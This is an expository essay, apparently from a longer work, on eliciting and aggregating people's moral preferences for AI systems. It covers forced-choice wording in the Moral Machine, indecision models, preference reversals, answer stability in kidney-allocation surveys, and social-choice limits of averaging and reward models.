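Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the wording favored the new option. The other answers told the car to kill one group and save the other, while the third told it to treat their lives equally and didn't mention killing. The same policy could be described as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people, which sounds much worse. Visitors could not say directly that a car should ignore age, but Awad and colleagues noted that they could have ignored it in their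 own choices. If millions had done so, the experiment would have found no effect of age.

In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray had reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of the respondents, 92.6% chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Wording may not explain all of that drop, because the first study used samples designed to resemble the two countries' populations and the second used volunteers from an online panel.

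The reply also included unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could set nine sliders to show how much each consideration should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Awad and colleagues analyzed the settings of 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. Most visitors' settings confirmed the four strong preferences from the experiment, for humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians crossing legally. The most common setting for gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers was equality, which matched the weak effects in the experiment. The sliders and decisions clearly differed only on social status, where visitors had favored high-status people in their decisions but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

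Each slider started at a rough estimate based on the visitor's own decisions, so anyone who left it there appeared to confirm those decisions. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted, for each slider, only the people who had moved it. This makes the pattern more credible, but the starting point could still have influenced where those people stopped.

The two teams' data agree on gender, and their main disagreement is about age. Bigman and Gray showed that a large majority in a forced choice can come from people who want the car to ignore the feature, and the slider data confirm that this happened with status too. Awad and colleagues showed that forcing doesn't explain everything the Moral Machine found, since most people still want to save more lives when they can choose equality.

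Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "treat equally" doesn't tell a car what to do, which helps explain why the question about age is so difficult. A car that ignores gender must still hit someone. It could stay on course, choose at random or alternate between swerving and staying. Staying on course is impartial, but it gives the person in the way no chance of survival, so it isn't equal treatment in every sense.

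They asked 102 people to choose between saving one person, saving the other and following one of these impartial rules. Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. They chose it in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but in only 41% of the age dilemmas. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, by contrast, 77% and 61% wanted young and old treated equally. Most people therefore want to ignore gender under every wording, but whether they want to ignore age depends heavily on how a survey describes the alternative.

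Participants in Bigman and Gray's third study chose between whole rules, which is closer to the decision a designer makes. Of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status. But this question combines age with features that almost everyone wants cars to ignore, so the result doesn't show what people think about age alone.

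### Models with room for indecision

Developers can discard ties, as OpenAI did in its 2022 training data, or use them. The simplest way to use them is to add a third outcome to the Bradley–Terry model. In a version that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, if A's score is g higher than B's, the probabilities are

P(A) = e^(g/2) / D, P(B) = e^(−g/2) / D, P(tie) = ν / D,

where D is the sum of the three numerators and ν sets how readily people declare a tie. In the earlier kidney example the gap was 0.2. If ν is 1, 37% choose A, 30% choose B and 33% call it a tie. With a gap of 4, ties fall to 12%. Frequent ties are therefore evidence that two scores are close. Flanigan and Si cite a 2024 study that applied tie models to language models and found that ignoring ties makes learning less accurate.

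In this model, ties are always most likely when two options have similar scores. McElfresh and colleagues compared five models to test whether people also flip coins for other reasons. One is equivalent to Davidson's formula with the scores on a different scale. In the other four, people tend to flip a coin when the scores are far apart, when both patients score low, when both score high, or when neither patient is clearly ahead on every feature.

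In a second survey, 132 people judged 40 random pairs each and could again choose the coin. The researchers set aside 26 people who never chose it and fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers. The model based on close scores fit best for 29 of these 106 people, and the one based on two high scores fit best for 22. A neural network fit best for 30, but for the median person it predicted the other half of the answers worse than guessing.

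The gains were small. For the median person, the model based on two high scores assigned a typical probability of about 44% to the actual answers, compared with 41% for a standard model and 33% for guessing. The study had only 20 answers to fit per person, so it can't reliably show why a particular individual flips a coin, but it does give reason to doubt that one explanation fits everyone.

Flanigan and Si separate the reasons for each option. In their priority model, where a person weighs several priorities for how a rule should behave, the reasons for A add up to one score, s⁺, and the reasons for B to another, s⁻. The person is indifferent if the total, s⁺ + s⁻, falls below a threshold. They are conflicted if the total is large enough but the two sides are nearly balanced:

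|s⁺ − s⁻| < τ × (s⁺ + s⁻),

where τ is a second threshold. Suppose a respondent gives years 68% of the weight and dependents 32%, with 20 years and two dependents each counting as a full unit. Both thresholds are 0.25.

| Comparison | Reasons for the first patient | Reasons for the second patient | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, no dependents, against 10 years, two dependents | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 | Conflicted |
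| 20 years, no dependents, against 19.4 years, no dependents | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | Indifferent |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same nearly even split in both cases.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or expressing discomfort, in 20 interviews about kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues had conducted. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on two or more of the three comparisons in 8. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But Keswani and colleagues had expected all three comparisons to be difficult, and people hedge about easy questions too, so these counts don't show how often indecision occurs in an ordinary survey.

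### What forcing an answer costs

Flanigan and Si then simulated the effect of forced choices on learning. The simulated people weighed five features, and the program chose its questions to narrow down those weights. The program assumed people always answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. But when undecided, some chose at random, some went by the most important feature that clearly favored one candidate, and some chose the candidate most like themselves.

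The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the resulting decisions were usually good. On average, the system lost 0.5% of the value at stake with the coin-tossers, 1.1% with those who relied on one feature and 2.6% with those who favored people like themselves. In the worst possible cases, it lost 21%, 17% and 39% respectively. A designer who only needs sensible decisions in typical cases could tolerate forced choices, but one who wants to publish the weights or guard against rare disasters has more reason to worry about them.

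Letting people answer "cannot decide" also made learning faster. In one setting with moderately frequent indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 (the maximum is 2) after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when simulated people answered every forced question exactly as the standard model assumes, and 0.34 when the program discarded the questions they couldn't answer.

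An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the reasons on the two sides nearly balance. In the earlier picture of possible weights, an ordinary answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line, while "cannot decide" can leave only a narrow band around the line. Also asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted barely changed learning speed. This is convenient because real people may find the two hard to tell apart.

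The advantage disappeared in the setting where people were undecided most often. Flanigan and Si also acknowledge that their simulated people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real people might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking. Their program chose questions for which an undecided answer would be informative, so the benefit could be smaller with random questions.

### When the person cannot decide

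A system that has learned where people are undecided still has to act. Language models have tended not to recognize such cases. Dickerson and colleagues gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same kind of kidney comparisons and found that they rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers replaced that option with answers such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Training four smaller models on 3,960 human answers made them flip the coin more often, but people had chosen a patient in over 60% of the cases where these models flipped it. The models also chose a patient in over 75% of the cases where people had flipped the coin.

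One proposal is to hand hard cases back to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang calls designing AI to recognize hard cases "a necessary fix" for alignment. People would then resolve each case by committing to one of the options. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), however, Wang argues that agents built to optimize several objectives can't identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a human involved is not enough in many settings. People may have time to deliberate over a transplant but not over an imminent car crash.

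Before referring a case to anyone, a system could look for an option that the question left out. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two new options to each of 307 moral dilemmas, one a compromise and the other a way of changing the problem. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time. Random choice among the four options would have produced 50%, so the preference is modest. Some cases also allow no compromise, such as when two patients need the same kidney.

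When no better option exists and nobody has time to decide, the system could choose any option that isn't worse than another, but it would need a safeguard. Suppose it provisionally assigns the kidney to A, then switches to B, whom the respondent can't rank against A. It then switches to C, who is exactly like A except for gaining only 19 years, and whom the respondent can't rank against B either. Each switch seems permissible, but the kidney has gone to someone with a weaker claim than A's. Broome's answer for human choosers is that choosing B over A also means choosing B over anything worse than A. A system could follow this rule by recording the options it has passed over.

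Designers can also ask people in advance how to settle cases that those people can't decide. Someone who can't rank A and B may have a clear opinion about whether to toss a coin, favor whoever has waited longer or leave the decision to a doctor. The tie-breaking rule matters more for a system than for one person, because the system will apply it thousands of times. If it always breaks ties in favor of more years of life, patients like B will lose every close case, even though the people it learned from never judged that they should.

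## Answers that change over time and with the wording

A respondent who chooses between two patients today may choose differently next week, or when a researcher puts the question another way. Most surveys of moral preferences can't detect this because they include each question only once, in one format. The meaning of a changed answer depends partly on whether the respondent had a preference before being asked.

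According to *Knowing What You Want* (2011), researchers take it on faith that people have fairly well-defined opinions, which careful questions uncover. The rival view is that people often construct their preferences while answering. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates the difference with an old story about baseball umpires, in which one says he calls pitches as they are and another says they are nothing until he calls them. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues that people can't know what they want in every situation, so they must work out specific preferences from more basic values. For example, a respondent may never have considered how many years of life one dependent is worth before taking a survey.

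### Preference reversals

The classic evidence that people construct preferences comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

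The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from one utility function, students would set a higher price on the bet they had chosen. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred across six pairs.

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
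|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet about half the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

Carelessness can't explain the pattern. Suppose a share p of the answers come from a true preference for the safer bet, and people misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The four percentages then give p(1 − p) as about 0.295. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The closest value, one half, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

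Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. Later experiments that Slovic reviews support this. In one, overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of reversals. In another, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of cash, as expected if people give cash prizes more weight when their answer is also an amount of cash.

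Higher stakes did not remove the effect. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic report results from a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played similar bets with their own money. When players had chosen the safer of two favorable bets, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal occurred only 10% of the time. According to Slovic, economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it. Reversals disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to answer consistently, but a survey about kidneys gives them neither feedback nor a financial penalty for contradicting themselves.

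Asking the same question again doesn't necessarily expose a reversal. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a safer bet over a long shot all three times. He also priced the safer bet at 400 points every time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His prices always ranked the long shot higher, which contradicted his choices.

Gambles are very different from moral judgments, and Lichtenstein and Slovic designed these pairs to produce reversals. But answers to moral surveys also depend on format. A health condition can score differently under a standard gamble than under a time trade-off, and support for treating young and old equally varies with the wording. Some of those differences arise because the questions ask about different things. The reversals are clearer evidence that format itself affects answers, since utility theory requires a person's choices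 and selling prices to agree. A researcher who fits a utility function to answers in one format can't assume that another format would have produced the same function.

### How often people change their answers

The simplest way to measure change over time is to ask the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues did this with comparisons between kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to complete ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. They analyzed only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

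For each repeated pair, they calculated

response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer / times they answered.

Someone who chooses the same patient in 8 answers out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

In the second study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% for the three easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed. For the three controversial pairs, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. In the first study, which described patients by four features instead of five, stability on the harder pairs was higher, at 90% to 95%.

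In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with eight features. They invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and again repeated six pairs twice per session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. Those 404 departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favored the same patient. People who drop out of a survey may well be less careful than those who stay, so these figures could understate how often a typical respondent changes an answer.

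### What an 86% stable answer shows

These results may look like bad news for anyone who fits scores to a single session. But the Bradley–Terry model never assumed that people always answer the same way. If a person gives one answer 86% of the time, the model puts the gap between the two patients' scores at

ln(0.86 / 0.14) ≈ 1.8.

A 99% stable answer implies a gap of about 4.6.

The model also predicts that people will change their answers most often when the scores are close, and they did. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that stability on the controversial pairs rose with the gap between the fitted scores (rank correlation 0.54). The inconsistent answers don't seem to be due to rushing, since on one controversial pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. One would expect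 both the slowness and the inconsistency if the choice was close.

That pair resembles patients A and B, and respondents split 47% to 53% on it. If each respondent had been that evenly divided, stability would have been around 60%, but it was 86%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each favored one option fairly consistently. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers would hide this, because it would show only a gap of 0.12 between the two options' scores.

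Random flips still cause some errors. If someone is 86% stable, a single answer has a 14% chance of differing from their usual one. Asking three times and taking the majority would cut that to about 5% if the flips are independent. The benefit is smaller for people closer to 50%. Programs that choose their own questions are more exposed to the problem because they look for close calls, where answers are least stable, as Boerstler and colleagues point out.

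Giving a model a measure of how stable people's answers are doesn't help much. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a stability measure to models trained on kidney surveys of the same design. Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 91.7% for one type of model in the smaller survey and fell from 87.0% to 86.3% for another type in the larger one.

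### Whether the weights themselves drift

A change in the weights would be more serious. If a respondent treats having a dependent as worth eight years of life this week and two next week, collecting more answers won't make the estimate of her weights converge, because she has no fixed weights.

To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The researchers also simulated people who answered the same questions by a strict rule, deciding by waiting time, then by dependents if waiting times were equal, and so on. Two models of the same simulated person agreed 89% of the time.

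Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide, but their simulated people never made mistakes. Someone with fixed weights who sometimes answers close calls differently would also produce a slightly different model in each session, since each model learns from only 60 answers. A fairer comparison would simulate people with fixed weights and realistic noise.

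Keswani and colleagues' data allow a better test, because random flips should reduce agreement equally whether two sessions are two days or eight days apart. They measured agreement on 10,000 random pairs and corrected it for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Model stability is 1 when two models agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, it is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. The correlation is weak, but random flips in people's answers wouldn't produce it if their weights were fixed.

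They then divided people at the median of each measure. The answers of the 147 people who were stable on both were much easier to predict than those of the 153 who were unstable on both. For neural networks each trained on one person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

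Higher error rates can occur without drift. If a person gives their usual answer to a hard question only 80% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of those answers, even if the person's weights never change. An increase in errors over time is stronger evidence of drift. For the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. The trend for models trained on the second session fell just short of statistical significance.

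The evidence supports both noise and some drift, with the drift concentrated in certain people. A Bradley–Terry model can account for the noise, but it needs a rule for how weights change to account for the drift. A system that uses one session's weights for years depends on those weights changing little. Keswani and colleagues' study lasted less than two weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about how much a doctor's views might change over a career.

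### Which answer to follow

Suppose a respondent's answers in March imply that one dependent is worth eight years of life, and her answers in June imply that one is worth two years. Under the March weights, a kidney goes to patient B (10 years, two dependents) over patient A (20 years, none), by 26 to 20. Under the June weights, it goes to A, by 20 to 14. A hospital that asked her both times has to decide which weights to use.

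An obvious reason to favor the June answers is that people are entitled to change their minds. She may have met families of transplant patients, or thought harder about what a few more years of life are worth. Keswani and colleagues cite a training method that, for a similar reason, gives recent choices more weight. Preferences may also become better formed with practice, so that a person experiments in the first few answers and comes closer to a settled view in later ones.

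The argument for using the March answers is that later answers can be worse as well as better. After hundreds of similar questions, a respondent may look only at the feature that is easiest to compare. The system might also have influenced her. If a hospital had started using a program in April that favored years of life, her June answers might partly reflect what she had grown used to, and following them would let the program influence its own objective. Her March answers avoid that problem, but they can't reflect anything she has learned since.

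Averaging works well when answers vary at random around a fixed view, but she held two different views at different times. The average, which was never her view, gives a dependent a weight of five years. This makes B's score 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 and leaves the two patients exactly tied, although she was never undecided between them.

One could instead show her both sets of answers and ask which she stands by. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something like this with 14 students who played for real money. Before each final choice or price, the experimenter reminded the student of his earlier answers to that question and invited him to reconsider. Eleven still made reversals of the expected kind. An interviewer then put each student's choices and prices side by side. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and two refused to change anything.

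The other three changed their answers only after hearing how those answers could make them lose points. At his final prices, the student in the transcript should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he said he preferred, and sell that for 400. He would again own neither bet but have 150 fewer points. If he repeated the trades, he would keep losing points without ever playing a bet.

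This is a good reason to revise something, but it doesn't show whether the price or the choice was the mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic also say that the interviewer became increasingly directive with students who held out, so some of the new answers may have reflected the interviewer's views as much as the student's. One student defended the inconsistency, saying that he used different methods to value a bet and to choose between bets.

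If people construct their preferences, every method of eliciting them influences them. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude that survey designers should work like architects building a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering an existing one. A designer would have to defend the process, including what information people received and whether they heard the arguments on both sides. That standard is easier to apply than "the respondent's true preference", but two defensible processes could still lead the same person to different answers.

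In moral surveys, asking people to reflect is most justified when they have clearly changed their view, because neither the date of an answer nor an average of the answers can show which view they would endorse. For ordinary close calls, repeating the question a few times takes less effort and is probably good enough.

### Moral learning or fatigue

Choosing between early and late answers would be easier if researchers knew why people changed. Keswani and colleagues found that the people with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. This might be moral learning, in which people discover what they care about and stop being distracted by the rest, or it might be mental fatigue. The choices look the same either way, but a system should follow the later answers if people were learning and the earlier ones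 if they were tired.

The less stable people are no easier to interpret. Those who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case researchers should keep asking. They may think every case deserves fresh consideration. Or they may not have been trying very hard, which would explain why they answered faster than people whose answers changed about as often but whose fitted models stayed steady.

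Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about two days apart, so tiredness should have worn off between them, though boredom with the task might not have. Researchers could invite people back after several months and ask a short set of new questions. If people went back to using more features, fatigue or boredom would be the more likely explanation. If they still relied on the same few, that would suggest learning, although a shortcut can also become a habit.

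Keswani and colleagues also asked people directly, at the end of the fifth session, to rate how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the fitted weights least well for people with the steadiest answers, who tended to say that more features mattered than their choices reflected. Perhaps they had stopped using features they still thought were important, which would count in favor of their earlier answers. Or they may have listed features they thought ought to matter but had never given much weight.

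## Combining many people's answers into one objective

Even if every respondent's weights stayed fixed, people would still disagree with each other, and a hospital would need one rule for all of them. Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers before fitting their kidney scores, and the heart study averaged people's weights. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has two classic theorems about steps like these, one for cardinal utilities and one for rankings alone.

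### Harsanyi's theorem and comparisons between people

Harsanyi's 1955 paper, which distinguished personal from ethical preferences, also contains a theorem about aggregation. It has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the expected utility axioms.
- The collective preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone finds two gambles equally good, the collective ranking also puts them level.

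Under these conditions, the collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_n u_n.

The third condition makes collective utility depend only on individual utilities. The axioms require the utility of a gamble, for each person and for the collective, to be the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Collective utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the collective ranking must also favor any gamble that some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

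The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and people's choices can't determine them either. Suppose one person gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while another does the reverse. With equal weights, the options tie. But a person's utilities have no natural unit, so we can multiply the second person's numbers by 3 and they still represent the same preferences. B then wins by 3 to 1. To choose between the two versions, someone has to judge how much the outcome matters to one person compared with the other.

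Any method that averages utilities implicitly judges how one person's gains compare with another's. In the heart study, each person's six weights add up to 1, so moving from the worst result on every measure to the best counts as the same gain for everyone. This is a reasonable way to give people equal influence, but it would hide that some people care far more about heart allocation than others.

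Some people also reject the second condition. Diamond argued against this use of the axioms with an example in which preferring to toss a coin between two patients violates independence. Someone who thinks a fair chance matters in itself has no reason to accept a weighted sum of utilities.

### Arrow's theorem and rankings alone

A designer could try to avoid comparing utilities by using only people's rankings. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this leads to a different problem. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, and that a method must satisfy these conditions:

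- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive collective ranking.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y, and not on any other option.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No method satisfies them all. For example, a user asks a chatbot what to do about a friend who cheated in an exam. Response A urges the user to report the friend, B sets out both sides, and C advises against reporting. Of the people surveyed, 55% rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

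A wins both of its majority contests by 55 to 45. The Borda count, another well-known method, gives each response two points for every first place and one for every second. Per 100 people, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45, so B wins. Without C, A would beat B under either method. The Borda count therefore violates the fourth condition, because the presence of C changes the order of A and B.

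Majority votes between pairs of responses satisfy that condition but can fail to produce a ranking. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Arrow's theorem means that a designer who uses only rankings has to give up at least one of its conditions. Different voting rules give up different conditions, and the theorem doesn't imply that they are all equally bad.

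### Models that vote

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to resolve dilemmas by predicting how the public would vote when there is no time to hold a vote. They used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. For each person, they fitted a linear version of Thurstone's model with 23 features, such as the number of girls or dogs in each group and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Running 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash, so they averaged everyone's weights in advance to make one summary model.

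They still had to choose a voting rule, and different rules can choose different winners. They proved that the choice doesn't matter in their system, as long as the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option worse off because people rank it higher. When applied to the rankings that the summary model generates, every such rule puts the option with the highest average score first or tied for first, so the car only has to compute one score per option.

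The agreement comes from how the summary model treats noise. The model gives each option a single score and adds random noise of the same size to each. This describes an imaginary electorate whose members share one set of scores and differ only by chance, so it can't contain two opposed camps.

In the chatbot example, averaging people's scores decides the outcome before any voting rule is applied. Suppose the fitted scores are 4, 2 and 0 for each person's first, second and third choices. Apart from some noise, the individual models reproduce the split, and A beats B with about 54% of the vote. Averaging the scores gives 2.2 for A, 2.9 for B and 0.9 for C. In the imaginary electorate built from these averages, 76% prefer B to A, and every rule covered by the theorem selects B, although the rules still disagree when applied to the real people.

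*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended the agreement to more rules and more kinds of noise. It also showed how much the result depends on such assumptions. When people can have any rankings at all, seven well-known rules can select one option over another even if at least as many people prefer the other.

In practice, the loss may be small. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with the Borda winners from the individual models' rankings in 3,000 test cases. The choices matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so averaging rarely overturned a majority of the fitted models. They didn't test whether other voting rules would have agreed for larger sets. The individual models are also rough, because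 each had to learn 23 weights from only about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that predicted people's answers more accurately on the same data. That work assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help fit all the models.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues applied the approach on a smaller scale in WeBuildAI, a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that delivers donated food. The options were hundreds of organizations that could receive a donation. The voters were models of a few dozen people with a stake in the result, including donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of these participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. The participants knew the subject and answered carefully, which one can't assume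 of visitors to a website.

### How a minority fares when weights are averaged

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton examined averaging in a population of two groups, each with its own shared weights. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority prevails in a smaller fraction of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

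The result is easier to see if each group's weights are drawn as an arrow of the same length. If the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, the average arrow lies 23 degrees from the majority's. When the cases to be decided are spread evenly in all directions, the minority then wins 23/90, or 26%, of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average lies only 19 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 19/150, or 13%.

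Averaging is still better for the minority than a vote between the individual models, which the minority would always lose. But averaging also rewards exaggeration. Feffer and colleagues found that when people report their weights strategically, a stable outcome doesn't always exist, and when it does, the majority wins every dispute.

### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Chatbot developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons instead of fitting individual models. If they collect the same number of comparisons for each pair of responses in the example, the best fit gives A a score of 0, B 0.53 and C −0.99.

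| Pair | People who prefer the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most prefer A. It predicts the wrong win rate for every pair, but its average win rate for each response matches the data exactly, at 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C.

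This always happens when a model can give every response its own score. At the scores that maximize the likelihood,

average of σ(s_A − s_k) over the other responses k = A's actual average win rate.

Raising s_A raises the left-hand side, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Ranking by average win rate gives the same order as ranking by Borda points. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Zermelo's work on chess. Ranking by average win rate makes sense in a chess tournament, where a player's results are evidence of skill. In moral surveys, it favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrower majority loves and others hate. Critics of the Borda count object that this rewards blandness.

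B may well be the better response here. If the majority likes B nearly as much as A and the minority can't stand A, choosing B makes people better off on average. But if the majority thinks B is a spineless evasion and the minority barely minds which response it gets, A is better, even though the rankings are the same.

The winner also depends on choices that look technical. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the split on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, A comes first. Near-duplicate responses, which chatbots constantly generate, can also change the winner. Suppose the developers add A′, a slightly clumsier wording of A that everyone ranks just below it. A now wins 100% of its comparisons with A′ and 55% of its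 comparisons with each other response, an average of 70%. B averages 63%, so A comes first, although nobody has changed their mind or proposed a new answer.

People could also manipulate the result. If A's supporters falsely said that they preferred C to B, A would win with an average win rate of 55%, compared with 50% for C and 45% for B.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes disagreement between people as a case of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be who answered, what they were asked to judge, or the day they answered.

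They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do. On average, including it is worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, and the reward model scores that option higher. Ratings on a common scale would have shown the benefit, provided that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the options by average utility from comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

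They also prove that if hidden context shifts the utility of each option independently and in the same way, then under mild conditions the reward model does rank options by average utility. That assumption fits random errors quite well, but not the Pell Grant case, where the hidden context is income and mainly affects one option. Whether pooling answers is harmless therefore depends on whether people disagree by mistake or because their interests or values differ.

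### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large the loss can be. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and makes choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with β times the utility as the score. A larger β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

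If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For β = 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best possible average. The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose 2.5% of people give option a a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 97.5% give a 0 and everything else 0.01. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, and every pair of options splits 50–50. Option a is about 2.5 times as good on average as any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

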